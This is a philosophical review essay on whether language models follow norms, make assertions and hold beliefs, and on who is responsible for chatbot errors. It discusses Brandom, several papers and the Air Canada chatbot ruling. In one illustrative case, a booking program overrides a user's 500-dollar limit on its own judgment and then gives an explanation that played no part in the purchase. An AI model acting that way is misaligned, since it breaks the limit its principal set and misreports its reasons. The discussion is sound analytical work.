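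Statistical training doesn't by itself show that a model can't follow norms. A neuroscientist could describe a child's learning as changes in the strength of connections between cells, and that description would leave out norms just as completely. Brandom's argument that norms can't be reduced to regularities applies to people as well as machines, which is why he needed the example of the teacher who crosses out the pupil's 11. So critics need to show that something is missing from the way people correct models.

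### Correcting a child and correcting a model

For most of its training, a language model learns to predict whatever somebody wrote, and nobody corrects it in the relevant sense. If a web page says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, training on that page makes "Sydney" more probable after "The capital of Australia is". Human feedback is different because a rater who prefers "Canberra" treats that answer as right and "Sydney" as wrong, as the teacher did.

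Like the teacher's crossings-out, the raters' choices fit more than one pattern. If the true answer in every pair they rank is also the more convincing one, their rankings fit "Say what is true" and "Say what a rater will believe" equally well, and a reward model trained on those rankings gets no information about which was intended. A child might similarly learn to say whatever pleases her mother, but her mother can later find out that the child said something false and explain what was wrong with it. The child can also ask why, or insist that her mother is mistaken. A rater who clicks on the better of two answers doesn't explain the choice and usually can't hear objections to it.

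It also matters whether the corrector attributes the mistake to the one being corrected. A baker who throws away a burnt loaf thinks the loaf is bad, but doesn't think it made a mistake. A rater may likewise judge a model's answer as a substandard product. Sambrotta is right that this differs from correcting a child. But the difference lies in the corrector's attitude, so it could disappear without any change to the model. Users already seem to attribute mistakes to models when they tell them, "That's not what you said before."

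Brandom treats attributing commitments as basic, so he can't dismiss these users as irrelevant, but he can't let their attitudes settle the question either. The three-year-olds in the experiment by Rakoczy and colleagues held a puppet, Max, to the rules, but nobody would say that the puppet had undertaken to follow them. Sambrotta is sympathetic to a similar account of chatbots, on which users engage in a kind of make-believe and treat the outputs as if they were an agent's assertions.

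Unlike Max, a child comes to take part in the correcting herself. She objects to what others do, answers their objections and holds her own claims to the standards she applies to theirs. Sellars thought a child's first reports were only habits, so starting with habits doesn't count against a model. The question is whether the model later treats a correction as a reason or just as a cue to apologize. Suppose a model says that Australia's capital is Sydney and that the federal parliament sits there. If a user says that the capital is Canberra, the model should also withdraw its claim about the parliament. And if a user insists on Sydney, the model should sometimes refuse to give way, since a model that agrees with every objection hasn't learned anything about capitals.

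Sambrotta would say that passing such tests is not enough, because no behaviour by itself can prove that a system takes part in the practice. Brandom's account implies the same, since it makes status depend on other people as well. But the psychologists, like parents, had only the children's behaviour as evidence. A critic who rejects all such evidence for models needs to explain how anyone can tell that a child is following a norm rather than acting from habit.

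Leighton makes a more specific criticism, which distinguishes norm-sensitivity from norm-responsibility. A norm-sensitive system adjusts its output to fit norms, while a norm-responsible agent also recognises that the norms bind her and that her claims are her own. Leighton thinks models are only norm-sensitive. If a model says that Australia's capital is Sydney and a user corrects it, the model apologises and says "Canberra", but it may say "Sydney" again in a new conversation. Leighton concludes that the model did not genuinely revise its answer. The repeated error does not show this, because a woman with severe amnesia can change her mind in the morning and need the same correction in the afternoon.

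Leighton's other example is better. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Given a dilemma, a model may reason to one course of action, and then to the opposite when someone frames the dilemma differently. A person who saw both pieces of reasoning would be under pressure to explain the difference or give one of them up. Leighton argues that a model merely treats its earlier reasoning as more text to continue, even if a memory feature retrieves it. If this is right, it is a real failure to be bound by a commitment. But the claim is partly empirical. One could test it by showing a model both pieces of reasoning and checking whether it reconciles them and whether the reconciliation affects what it does next.

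### Do the outputs mean anything?

A model can follow norms of inference only if there are claims for it to infer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that there are none, because an expression has meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced it had certain intentions, and models can't have these.

Suppose Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window", while everyone else can see what it is. Most people would judge that she said something false, even though her hearers would naturally take her to mean the equipment, so her intention helps determine what she said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think this applies to all words, because the conventions that give words their meanings are arbitrary and speakers must somehow select one set of them. For example, "There is something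 in the boot" is about footwear in Toronto but may be about a car in London. The intentions need not be conscious. Sita has two concepts that she expresses by "bat", and what she means depends on which one led her to speak.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye find nothing like this in a language model. Its tokens often don't match meaningful units of language. The letters "bat" correspond to the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. Networks of the same design can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the vectors indicates that they stand for words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare a model's output to a trail that an ant makes in the sand and that looks, by accident, like an English sentence. Readers give the output an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. This pretence can be useful. Someone who asks for a flying mammal and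 gets the output "a bat" will learn something by taking "bat" to refer to the animal.

The point about "bat" is true only of the model's input. Arai and Tsugawa explain that current models then represent a word differently in different contexts, so "bank" gets one representation in a passage about rivers and another in a passage about money. This looks like the kind of internal difference that separates Sita's two concepts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that these later vectors are also open to many interpretations, and this is the more serious part of their case.

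Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue against Piantadosi and Hill (2022), who hold in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that meaning arises from conceptual role. On that view, finding out whether a model's states have meaning requires examining how they relate to each other, and citing its training data or objective isn't enough. "And" should be an easy case, since its role is to let one infer "A and B" from A together with B, and either of them from "A and B". But an AND-gate, a circuit that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, has the same structure, and its 1s may stand for high voltage or a bright light. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that conforming to the rules for "and" expresses conjunction only if A and B already express propositions. One could add that if 1 stands for "false" and 0 for "true", the same circuit computes "or".

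Brandom can accept all this about circuits. He never claimed that "and" has a meaning in isolation, and the sentences it joins have inferential roles and incompatibilities of their own. A model reproduces a huge network of these, which leaves far fewer ways to interpret it, though possibly still more than one. In a mirror image of our world, people would use "left" for the direction we call right. Their books would have the same text as ours, including the statement that most people are right-handed. Training on their books would therefore produce the same model as training on ours, even though "left" refers to opposite directions in the two worlds.

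One answer is that the model borrows the meaning of "left" from the people who wrote its training text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a version of this by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. In the example, Lucy's only information about Peano is a claim on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following Kripke, that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor.

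Brandom doesn't need that intention. Burge's patient is answerable for what "arthritis" means because he uses a public word, whatever is going on in his mind. But the patient already belongs to the practice, and whether a model does is disputed. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain the meaning of Sita's words by the content of her concepts. Hattiangadi objected to Brandom that the behaviour of Emma and John fits both "blue" and "grue". If vectors are open to too many interpretations for the same reason, Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to explain why Sita's concepts are not.

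### How much depends on the theory of meaning

Leighton thinks whether models speak depends on the theory of meaning. Followers of Grice require speakers to have intentions about their audience, and so exclude models. Philosophers who ground meaning in causal contact with things disagree among themselves, since models have no such contact but learn from the writings of people who do. Those who ground it in biological function disagree about whether a designer's purpose is a good enough substitute. Leighton proposes to start from what these theories have in common, and to ask in what sense models take part in language and why one wants to know.

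Leighton borrows a distinction from the philosopher Huw Price. A fuel gauge represents by varying with its surroundings, which Price calls e-representation. A sentence may also represent by its place in a network of inferences, which he calls i-representation. Leighton holds that model outputs clearly have i-representation. A user can conclude from "The capital of France is Paris" that Paris is in France, whoever or whatever produced the sentence.

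Leighton puts model outputs in the same broad family as maps and inscriptions. That is a good reply to the charge that the outputs are meaningless, but it leaves open whether the model grasps the inferences they support. A railway timetable supports inferences too, and passengers can complain when it is wrong, but nobody supposes that the timetable grasps those inferences. Choosing a theory of meaning doesn't settle the question either. Sambrotta and Marchettoni both start from Brandom but disagree about what a system must do to count as giving reasons. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to disagreements about cognition as well as language.

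### Cameras and tools

Brandom's theory requires perception and action as well as inference. Arai and Tsugawa point out that a model trained only on text may fit what Brandom calls hyperinferentialism, which leaves out perception, but not his own theory. They think a model that also takes images could fit his theory.

Suppose a model with a camera produces "The bridge is closed" whenever there is a barrier across the road. It then responds reliably to its surroundings, as the parrot does, but it also makes the inferences that the parrot cannot. The model need not know that it is reliable, since other people could vouch for it, as the potsherd expert's colleagues did for her. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would object that nothing in the network records whether its numbers come from a picture, a text or the brain of a fish. But a single nerve signal doesn't carry a record of having come from an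 eye either, and Brandom's account depends on how the whole system uses the signal.

Tools matter more because a model that only receives photographs from its users can't take a second look. Many systems in 2026 can write a program, run it and read the result. If a model claims that its program will list the afternoon buses, and the program prints an error message, the result conflicts with the claim. The conflict comes from running the program and not from anyone's preference between two answers, much as the sour liquid conflicted with what people thought about acids. Leighton says that for people to treat a claim as being about the world, things such as instrument readings and failed actions must be able to count against it. A model that repairs its program and withdraws the claim is treating the error as evidence against what it said.

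Tools also supply something like action, since a model can produce "I'll run the test now" and then run it. A model that steers a delivery cart has a way of telling our "left" from its mirror image, because confusing them would send the cart down the wrong street. For Brandom, however, perception and action count only in something that already grasps inferences, since a thermostat also responds to its surroundings and acts on them. Perception and action may not make a model's claims dependable either. Poibeau argues in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* that a model may refer successfully to things and still produce false or unstable statements about them. For example, a model may steer the cart left correctly every time but tell one customer that the bridge is open and the next that it is closed.

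## Who answers for what an artificial speaker says

Suppose the town council puts a chatbot on its website. Ben asks it whether the bridge is open, and it answers, "Yes, the bridge is open." He sets off to take his brother to a hospital appointment and finds the bridge closed. When Ana was wrong about the bridge, she owed Ben a retraction. Now he might complain to the chatbot, the council, or the company that trained the chatbot's language model. Or perhaps nobody owes him anything and he should have checked. The answer depends partly on whether the chatbot asserted anything, and philosophers disagree about what asserting requires.

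### A speaker with something to lose

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) hold that something can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are, and only if those who deal with it can sanction it.

A model that has only learned to predict text does not meet the first requirement. Its outputs have at most the function of being likely continuations, and the most likely continuation of a conspiracy theorist's blog is more conspiracy theory. Developers can then fine-tune the model, training it further so that its answers are correct or supported by sources. Butlin and Viebahn think that the outputs of a fine-tuned model may have the function of describing, but that nobody can sanction the model for them.

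Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots* how Butlin and Viebahn reach this verdict. People can sanction a speaker only if they keep track of her credibility, she is sensitive to their assessments, and losing credibility is bad for her. Ben can remember that the chatbot misled him, and training on human feedback makes some models sensitive to people's assessments. But Butlin and Viebahn argue that current chatbots have no interests, so nothing can be good or bad for them. They suggest that to have interests, a system would probably need to be conscious or to care about something in itself or its surroundings.

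Butlin and Viebahn support the requirement with an imaginary thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its accuracy and it responds to their reports, yet nobody would say that it makes assertions. They think this is because the thermometer has nothing to lose.

### Between asserting and not asserting

Williams and Bayne reply that the thermometer lacks much besides interests. It can't defend or explain its readings, and it doesn't switch between stating facts, asking questions and telling stories. Chatbots do all of this to some degree. Williams and Bayne therefore call them proto-asserters, meaning that they have only some of an asserter's features, or have them in a weaker form.

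Their model is a toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "Zoo!" She may have a confused idea of what a zoo is, and she doesn't worry about her reputation for accuracy. But she can learn when someone tells her that the animal in her book is a rhinoceros, not a dinosaur. She is on her way to making assertions, as a child taking her first steps is on her way to walking.

Some evidence about chatbots comes from inside the models. In a 2024 study that Williams and Bayne cite, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns of activity in two models that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted this activity, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. This suggests something like belief affects what the models output. The models did worse at reasoning about what other people think, at least in studies up to 2024.

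Mitchell Green and Jan Michel deny that there can be partial speech acts, because they think promising and asserting are not matters of degree. Both sides may be partly right. The abilities that asserting requires can develop gradually, so "proto-asserter" may describe the chatbot accurately, but Ben still needs to know whether he may demand a retraction, and from whom. If a two-year-old had told him that the bridge was open, nobody would owe him anything, because he shouldn't have relied on a child that young for directions. The council, however, set up its chatbot to answer questions like his.

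### Speaking for someone else

Philip Nickel argued in 2013 that responsibility for artificial speech lies with people or companies, "or with nobody at all", and that holding a computer to a promise would be absurd. Similarly, when a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop to buy flour, she does the talking, but the request is his and he is responsible for it. In 2022 Green and Michel described a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines. The department implicitly endorses the system's output, so a driver who disputes a fine has to take it up with the department.

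On these views, the machine is a proxy, something that speaks on behalf of a person or organisation. The council's chatbot seems to fit, and an email that a chatbot drafts and Ben sends is an even clearer case. *Empty Commitments* (2026), which studies promises by AI agents, does not count text written for a user among the agent's own commitments.

Williams and Bayne object that many chatbots have no obvious person or organisation to speak for. If Ben had asked a general-purpose chatbot about the bridge, nobody at the company that made it would have written, read or approved the answer. They add an argument from Butlin and Viebahn. Someone who reads out another person's script only passes on that person's assertion. A spokesperson who chooses her own words makes her own assertions about what her employer thinks, and people can sanction her for getting it wrong. A chatbot composes its answers,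 so it is unlike the script reader, but to be like the spokesperson it would need the abilities that critics say it lacks.

This argument works better against the claim that the council *said* "The bridge is open" through its chatbot than against the claim that the council must *answer* for it. On Brandom's account, someone who signs a contract without reading it undertakes commitments she has never thought about. A council that tells residents to ask its chatbot about road closures has done something similar. The company behind a general-purpose chatbot may not have done so, especially if it tells users to check important answers.

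### Complaints with nobody to receive them

Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, accepts the proxy view for some cases and rejects it for others. He imagines "Alexa 2.0", a household assistant that keeps learning from its owner after she buys it. If she orders chocolate through it and receives socks, she should complain to Amazon. But suppose it tells her the sun is shining when it isn't, or fails to turn on the oven at six as she asked. Amazon warned her that the device would need time to learn, and its technicians find no fault in it. Nobody at the company controlled or could have foreseen the mistake, so Löhr thinks it would be wrong to blame Amazon.

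Yet speakers answer to particular people for their assertions and promises. If Alexa promises to buy something for its owner and doesn't, the owner in particular seems entitled to an explanation, but nobody owes her one. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap. Philosophers have discussed similar gaps for self-driving cars, but those usually involve an injury, and anyone might demand that someone answer for it.

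Löhr concludes that we can either deny that such machines speak, which leaves us with no words for what they do, or widen our notion of responsibility to include them. He prefers to widen it.

His argument moves too quickly from blame to commitment. Lack of control often excuses people from blame, but it doesn't always release them from what they owe. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan must pay if the friend doesn't, even if she could do little about it. Amazon could guarantee what Alexa says in the same way, and it would then owe something to the owner in particular. It probably hasn't guaranteed Alexa's passing remarks about the weather. In that case Nickel's "nobody at all" is a reasonable answer, and it fits how we already talk, since people say that a clock "says" ten past four without thinking that the clock owes them anything.

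Promises are harder to treat in this way, because clocks don't make promises. *Empty Commitments* offers a practical test: a commitment about the future is empty if the agent's setup gives it no way to do what it said, when the conditions are met and within the time allowed. An assistant that says "I'll remind you on Friday" makes an empty commitment if it can act only when the user writes to it. The statement "I can set reminders" doesn't count as a commitment, though it might be false.

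One of the paper's measures is the share of an agent's commitments about the future that are empty. Another is how often an agent refuses requests it could carry out, which would show if a developer had avoided empty promises by making the agent refuse everything. A developer can use these measures without deciding whether machines really promise, since the user misses her appointment either way. The developer can also fix the problem by giving the agent a scheduler or training it not to offer reminders, which is a reason to direct the user's complaint to whoever set up the agent.

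### Make-believe and respect

Perhaps nobody has made a claim to Ben. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless but have meaning within a game of make-believe. If an actor playing Brutus stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience will imagine a dagger, whatever the banana's grower intended. Users similarly treat a chatbot's text as a character's speech.

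People can learn facts from make-believe. Someone who hears that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where the town is, although Italy isn't a boot. Mallory uses this to explain how people can learn from chatbots without being deluded about them. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Weizenbaum thought people like her were deluded. Mallory thinks she was imagining a therapist, since she had watched Weizenbaum work on the program for months.

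Williams and Bayne object that on this view a chatbot differs from a calculator only in being a better prop. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that the text has meaning and treats questions about the system separately. It points out that developers who check whether a model is honest must assume that its outputs can be true or false. By the same reasoning, the sentence "The bridge is open" on the council's website can be false even if the chatbot that produced it is not a speaker.

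Ben's complaint is also a problem for the make-believe view. If one character in a play promises another some money, the second actor can't ask the first to pay. But Ben wasn't pretending when he drove to the bridge, and he isn't pretending when he complains. Mallory could reply that whoever provides a misleading prop is responsible for the harm it does, as a publisher might be for a bad map. This is sensible, but Ben would again have to take his complaint to the council.

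Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that chatbots also lack respect for their users. Ana has "discursive respect" for Ben if she tends to give proper weight to what he wants to find out and to speak accordingly. If she makes this effort and he makes none in return, he is taking advantage of her. So if chatbots had discursive respect for their users, users would owe them respect too. Almotahari argues that users owe them no such respect, and concludes that chatbots don't have it and therefore can't cooperate in conversation or pass on knowledge in the way that a successful assertion does.

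Someone who thinks chatbots do give proper weight to what users want could reverse this argument and conclude that we owe them some respect. The argument also helps little with Ben's problem, because Almotahari considers only assertions that succeed and treats deception as a departure from them. People usually ask who answers for a claim when something has gone wrong. Susy showed her friend Mary very little respect when she let her suspect an affair, but Mary could still hold Susy to what she had conveyed.

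### Who counts as keeping score

*Asymmetric Communication* holds that people keep score while models only supply candidate moves, and that better models would not change this. The people who receive an output enforce the standards of correctness, only people are accountable, and the output has whatever standing people give it. To undertake a commitment, something must be in a position where others can challenge and sanction it, and no test of its abilities can show that it is. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could put an artificial system in such a position.

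This follows Brandom in treating commitment as a social status. But saying that people are accountable leaves open which people. Ben himself might be, since he received the output and relied on it. Schlangen (2025), in *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, regards this as a danger. When a chatbot's output looks like an assertion but isn't one, people can find themselves responsible for a claim they thought someone else had committed to.

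| Account | What asserting requires | Verdict on chatbots | Who answers for a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butlin and Viebahn | Outputs that function to describe; a speaker others can sanction | They don't assert; fine-tuned models may meet the first requirement | A person, if she uses the chatbot to speak for her |
| Williams and Bayne | Several abilities that come in degrees | Proto-asserters | Left open |
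| Nickel; Green and Michel | Someone able to take responsibility | They speak as proxies | A person or company; for Nickel, sometimes nobody |
| Löhr | Commitments owed to the hearer | They speak only if we widen the notion of responsibility | Sometimes the company; otherwise the chatbot, in a wider sense |
| Mallory | Intentions or conventions, on the usual theories of meaning | They assert only in make-believe | Left open |
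| Almotahari | The ability to cooperate, which needs discursive respect | They don't assert | Left open |
| *Asymmetric Communication* | A position in which others can challenge and sanction the speaker | They supply candidate moves | People, but it doesn't say which |

### Whether anyone can sanction a model

Schlangen argues that if breaking a commitment can't have consequences, it isn't a commitment. Mistakes by chatbots do have consequences. Users stop relying on a model, developers retrain it, and companies withdraw it from service. It is less clear that any of these is a sanction against the model.

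Loss of trust is the closest to what Ben does when he refuses to accept Ana's next promise. But when the speaker is a model, it is hard to say what has lost that trust. The same model may be holding thousands of other conversations, and the one about the bridge is over. Schlangen says that this gives accountability "only in aggregate". A shop's reputation also works in aggregate, since a customer cheated by one clerk may avoid the whole shop, but the shop can also refund her.

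Retraining a model can improve its later answers, just as recalibrating a thermometer improves its later readings. Developers can therefore reduce a model's errors without holding the model responsible for them.

Of these three consequences, withdrawal most clearly hurts someone, but it hurts the company, which loses revenue from its customers. Although withdrawal looks more like dismissal, the company can restore the model from a backup, and if the model has no interests, being out of service doesn't make anything worse for it.

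Brandom's account does not obviously require the speaker to care about a sanction. In the community he imagines, an offender loses the right to attend the weekly festival. This is a sanction even if the offender hates festivals, because it changes what he is entitled to do. By that standard, Ben could sanction a chatbot just by refusing to take its word.

Butlin and Viebahn can answer that sanctions would be useless if speakers didn't care about them, because those speakers would have no reason to hold back from confident claims. But training can make a model less confident about doubtful claims without making it care about anything, provided the people who rate its answers catch its mistakes. So if sanctions only had to keep speakers reliable, a model would not need to care about them.

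Besides reliable answers in future, Ben wants someone to admit the mistake to him, and perhaps to pay for the taxi his brother had to take. A chatbot might write "I'm sorry, the bridge is closed", which would be a useful correction. But Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, point out that people apologise to express remorse, take responsibility and repair trust, whereas chatbots only echo the kinds of things people say. They doubt that chatbots are the kind of agent that can apologise.

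Ana could be penniless and still owe Ben the taxi fare, so a chatbot's inability to pay doesn't by itself show that it owes nothing. But Ben could still ask Ana for the money next year. For a chatbot to owe anything in this way, people would have to settle what counts as the same chatbot next year and what they could then demand of it. An institution could do some of this by registering each chatbot and requiring a deposit from which users could recover their losses. Ben would then get his fare, but the loss would fall on the chatbot's owner, who had put up the deposit. Schlangen makes a similar point about making chatbots legal persons. He thinks legal personhood ultimately rests on the responsibility of human beings, such as a chief executive.

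### Whether people blame the machine

Most people may not share the philosophers' doubts about whether machines can lie. *Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer 2021) reports a preregistered experiment with 399 participants that compared a human speaker with a robot. The experiment found that people were willing to attribute an intention to deceive to the robot, called its false statement a lie as readily as a human's, and blamed it as much.

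People who call a robot's statement a lie seem to treat the robot as having made a claim. This is some evidence against Mallory, whose account is meant to fit how people actually deal with machines. But people also say that a villain in a film is lying, and in a sense they mean it, so participants who used the word may still have been joining in a make-believe.

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) suggests that people can judge a machine's act and still hesitate to hold the machine responsible. The study compared three types of agent and varied what the agent knew and how things turned out. The type of agent made no significant difference to how wrong participants thought the act was (F = 0.277, p = 0.758). It had a small effect on how much they blamed the agent (F = 9.774, p < 0.001, partial eta squared = 0.038), and what the agent knew had a much larger effect (partial eta squared = 0.219).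 The effect of the outcome on blame also depended on the type of agent (F = 10.355, p < 0.001).

In other experiments, participants answered questions about the people behind the machine. For *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), 498 participants each read one of three stories. According to Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*, they found a robot that concealed one of its abilities more deceptive, and approved of it less, than one that lied about the outside world or one that seemed to have an ability it lacked. Participants usually blamed third parties such as developers, according to the publisher's summary, *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024).

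*Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, found that participants attributed little responsibility to chatbots when asked about them in general. Their ratings of how far chatbots control and are responsible for their own decisions and actions averaged 2.53 (SD 1.51), and the individual scores quoted in the study range from 1.0 to 5.86. About 30% described chatbots as machines without consciousness that are incapable of real understanding or moral responsibility. One of the study's categories for participants' explanations covers the view that AI is code that "can only inform".

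The studies used different questions and scales, so they don't show that people became less willing to blame machines between 2021 and 2025. A person could also consistently give all the typical answers, saying that the robot lied, that what it did was wrong, and that its developer should put things right. Most of the philosophical accounts assume that whoever makes a claim must also answer for it, but people may be willing to attribute the claim to the robot and the duty to answer for it to the developer.

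### What courts have decided

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver to Toronto. The website's chatbot said that passengers could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Moffatt bought tickets at full price and applied for the reduction within that time. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy.

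Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), the tribunal said that this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. It also saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

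The tribunal asked who had offered the information and whether Moffatt could reasonably rely on it. It did not need to decide whether the chatbot understood its answer or had anything to lose. This is close to the proxy view, but the tribunal did not have to find that anyone at Air Canada meant what the chatbot said. The airline could have taken more care over the chatbot as a whole, so it did not matter that nobody had controlled that particular answer. Löhr could say that his learning assistant is different, because Amazon warned its owner to expect mistakes. The decision also concerned a small sum and does not bind other courts.

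A warning did matter in a later American case. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) reports that OpenAI denied responsibility for its chatbot's statements. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the chatbot had warned the journalist about its limits and he had not believed the claim. A company's responsibility for an output therefore seems to depend on what it has led people to rely on. This principle helps Moffatt, but it also gives companies a reason to put warnings on everything, including answers they advertise as dependable.

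According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, American law treats either the company or the user as responsible for harm from a chatbot's words, never the chatbot. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her son's suicide. In her complaint, she held the company responsible for what its chatbot had said to him, while the company implied in its motion to dismiss that the user was responsible. The company also argued that the law protects the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue and declined, at that stage, to treat the output as speech. A court can avoid asking whose speech it is by considering only the users' right to *receive* speech, but the paper doubts that courts can do this forever.

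These cases assign responsibility after something has gone wrong. Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, proposes rules for what a chatbot may say in the first place, at least when the stakes are high. If a citizen asks whether a cabinet secretary is seriously corrupt, the chatbot should answer "yes" or "no" only if it can supply a certificate, which is a record of its grounds that auditors can check and the public can dispute. Otherwise it should answer "undetermined", which means it is not entitled to either answer, though there may still be a true one. The citizen might accept that the secretary took payments and still ask why only sums above 500,000 dollars count as serious. Jülich says that the institution that chose that figure, not the chatbot, must defend it.

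This rule would have barred the council's chatbot from telling Ben that the bridge was open unless it could cite, for example, an inspection that morning. Ben could then have asked the council who had inspected the bridge and when.

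## Attributing beliefs and reasons to an artificial agent

The tribunal that ruled against Air Canada did not have to decide whether the chatbot believed what it told Jake Moffatt. But a company that lets a program spend its customers' money needs to know what the program will do next, and a developer who finds a false statement wants to know whether the program was mistaken or deceptive. People commonly give three grounds for saying that an artificial agent believes something or acts for a reason. The inferentialist ground is what people may hold the agent to, the predictive ground is which beliefs and reasons best predict its behaviour, and the representational ground is what its internal states represent.

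### A ticket that cost too much

Chloe asks a travel company's booking program for a return flight to her cousin's wedding. The program replies, "I'll keep the total under 500 dollars." It then buys a ticket for 620 dollars and tells her, "The cheaper flight left only 35 minutes to change planes, and you can't risk missing the wedding."

Chloe can keep score from the messages alone, without knowing anything about how the program works. She attributes to the program, or to the company it speaks for, a practical commitment to stay under 500 dollars, which the purchase broke. The explanation gives a good reason to prefer the direct flight, but it doesn't cancel the limit. Only Chloe could do that, and the program didn't ask her, so she can fairly demand 120 dollars back.

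The company wants to know whether this will happen again, so it repeats the request many times, changing one detail at a time. The program still buys the direct flight when the cheaper one leaves three hours to change planes. But it stays under 500 dollars when the airline's page includes taxes and baggage in the listed price. Chloe's ticket had a listed price of 480 dollars, and another 140 dollars in charges appeared only on the receipt. The company can best predict the purchases by supposing that the program believes the listed price is the full price.

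A developer trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a network's internal activity, to detect whether the program is treating a trip as within budget. At the moment of purchase, the probe reads "within budget". When she changes the program's internal activity so that the probe reads "over budget", the program stops and asks for permission. She concludes that the program was mistaken about the price. If the probe had read "over budget" at the moment of purchase, she would have suspected that the program knew it was overspending.

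| Ground | What it attributes to the program | Evidence | What it is useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferentialist | A broken commitment to stay under 500 dollars, and a claim about the connection that needs defending | The messages and what Chloe could rely on | Deciding what Chloe is owed |
| Predictive | The belief that the listed price is the full price | Repeated purchases with details changed | Deciding which purchases to entrust to the program |
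| Representational | A state that represents the trip as within budget and leads to the purchase | Probes and changes to internal activity | Telling a mistake from a deception, and repairing the fault |

These attributions differ most in how they treat the program's explanation. Chloe can treat the short connection as the program's stated reason and ask for evidence of it. The company and the developer have found that the connection played no part in the purchase. Felix might similarly cite the dress code when he wears a tie out of habit. If the company had trusted the explanation, it might have trained the program to give less weight to short connections, and the program would have gone on misreading prices.

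### Belief as a tool for prediction

Daniel Dennett named the predictive strategy the intentional stance in 1971. One could predict a chess program's next move by studying its code or its circuits, but it is usually quicker to assume that it wants to win and will choose a sensible move. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that adopting this stance requires no assumptions about what the system is really like. According to *Large Language Models* (van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2023), people attribute mental states to one another for the same practical reason, to predict behaviour without following the underlying biology.

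Interpretationists go further and hold that having beliefs just is being predictable in this way. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's definition, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, raise a problem that such a view could solve. A library only passes on names that people have already used, but a language model can draw a figure out of keyboard characters and invent names for its parts. If the best explanation of this attributes to the model an intention to refer to those parts, an interpretationist can say that the model has that intention.

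Smolin and Wilder tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was the hidden enemy, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would score higher. For each case the researchers asked 16 questions, some about probabilities and others about what to do. They supposed that all of a model's answers about a case depend on one number z between 0 and 1, its degree of belief. For yes-or-no decisions they used the formula

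logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

Each question has its own α and β, which stay the same from case to case, so only z can explain why a model would test one patient and not another. The researchers estimated z from some answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable.

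They also described the same decision in different ways. If an event has probability p, a bet that wins r points if it happens and loses one point otherwise is worth taking when rp > 1 − p, or equivalently when p is above 1/(r + 1). If r is 2, the threshold is one third. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the decision was described as a bet than when the threshold was stated. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest model. Millière and Buckner report that Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, worry that models' answers vary too much with the prompt for their states to count as full beliefs. That worry is now weaker for capable models making decisions of this kind.

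But these were single decisions, and a promise has to govern later ones. Chloe's program could act consistently on its belief about prices and still break its promise. Someone who only wanted to predict the program would then revise her view of what it believes. Chloe would instead hold it to the limit it promised to keep, just as Ruth would have told Felix to put on a tie.

### What a model represents

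According to Millière and Buckner, theories of representation have converged on two conditions. An internal state must carry information about the thing it represents, and the system must use that information to guide what it does. The developer's probe tests the first condition, and her change to the program's activity tests the second.

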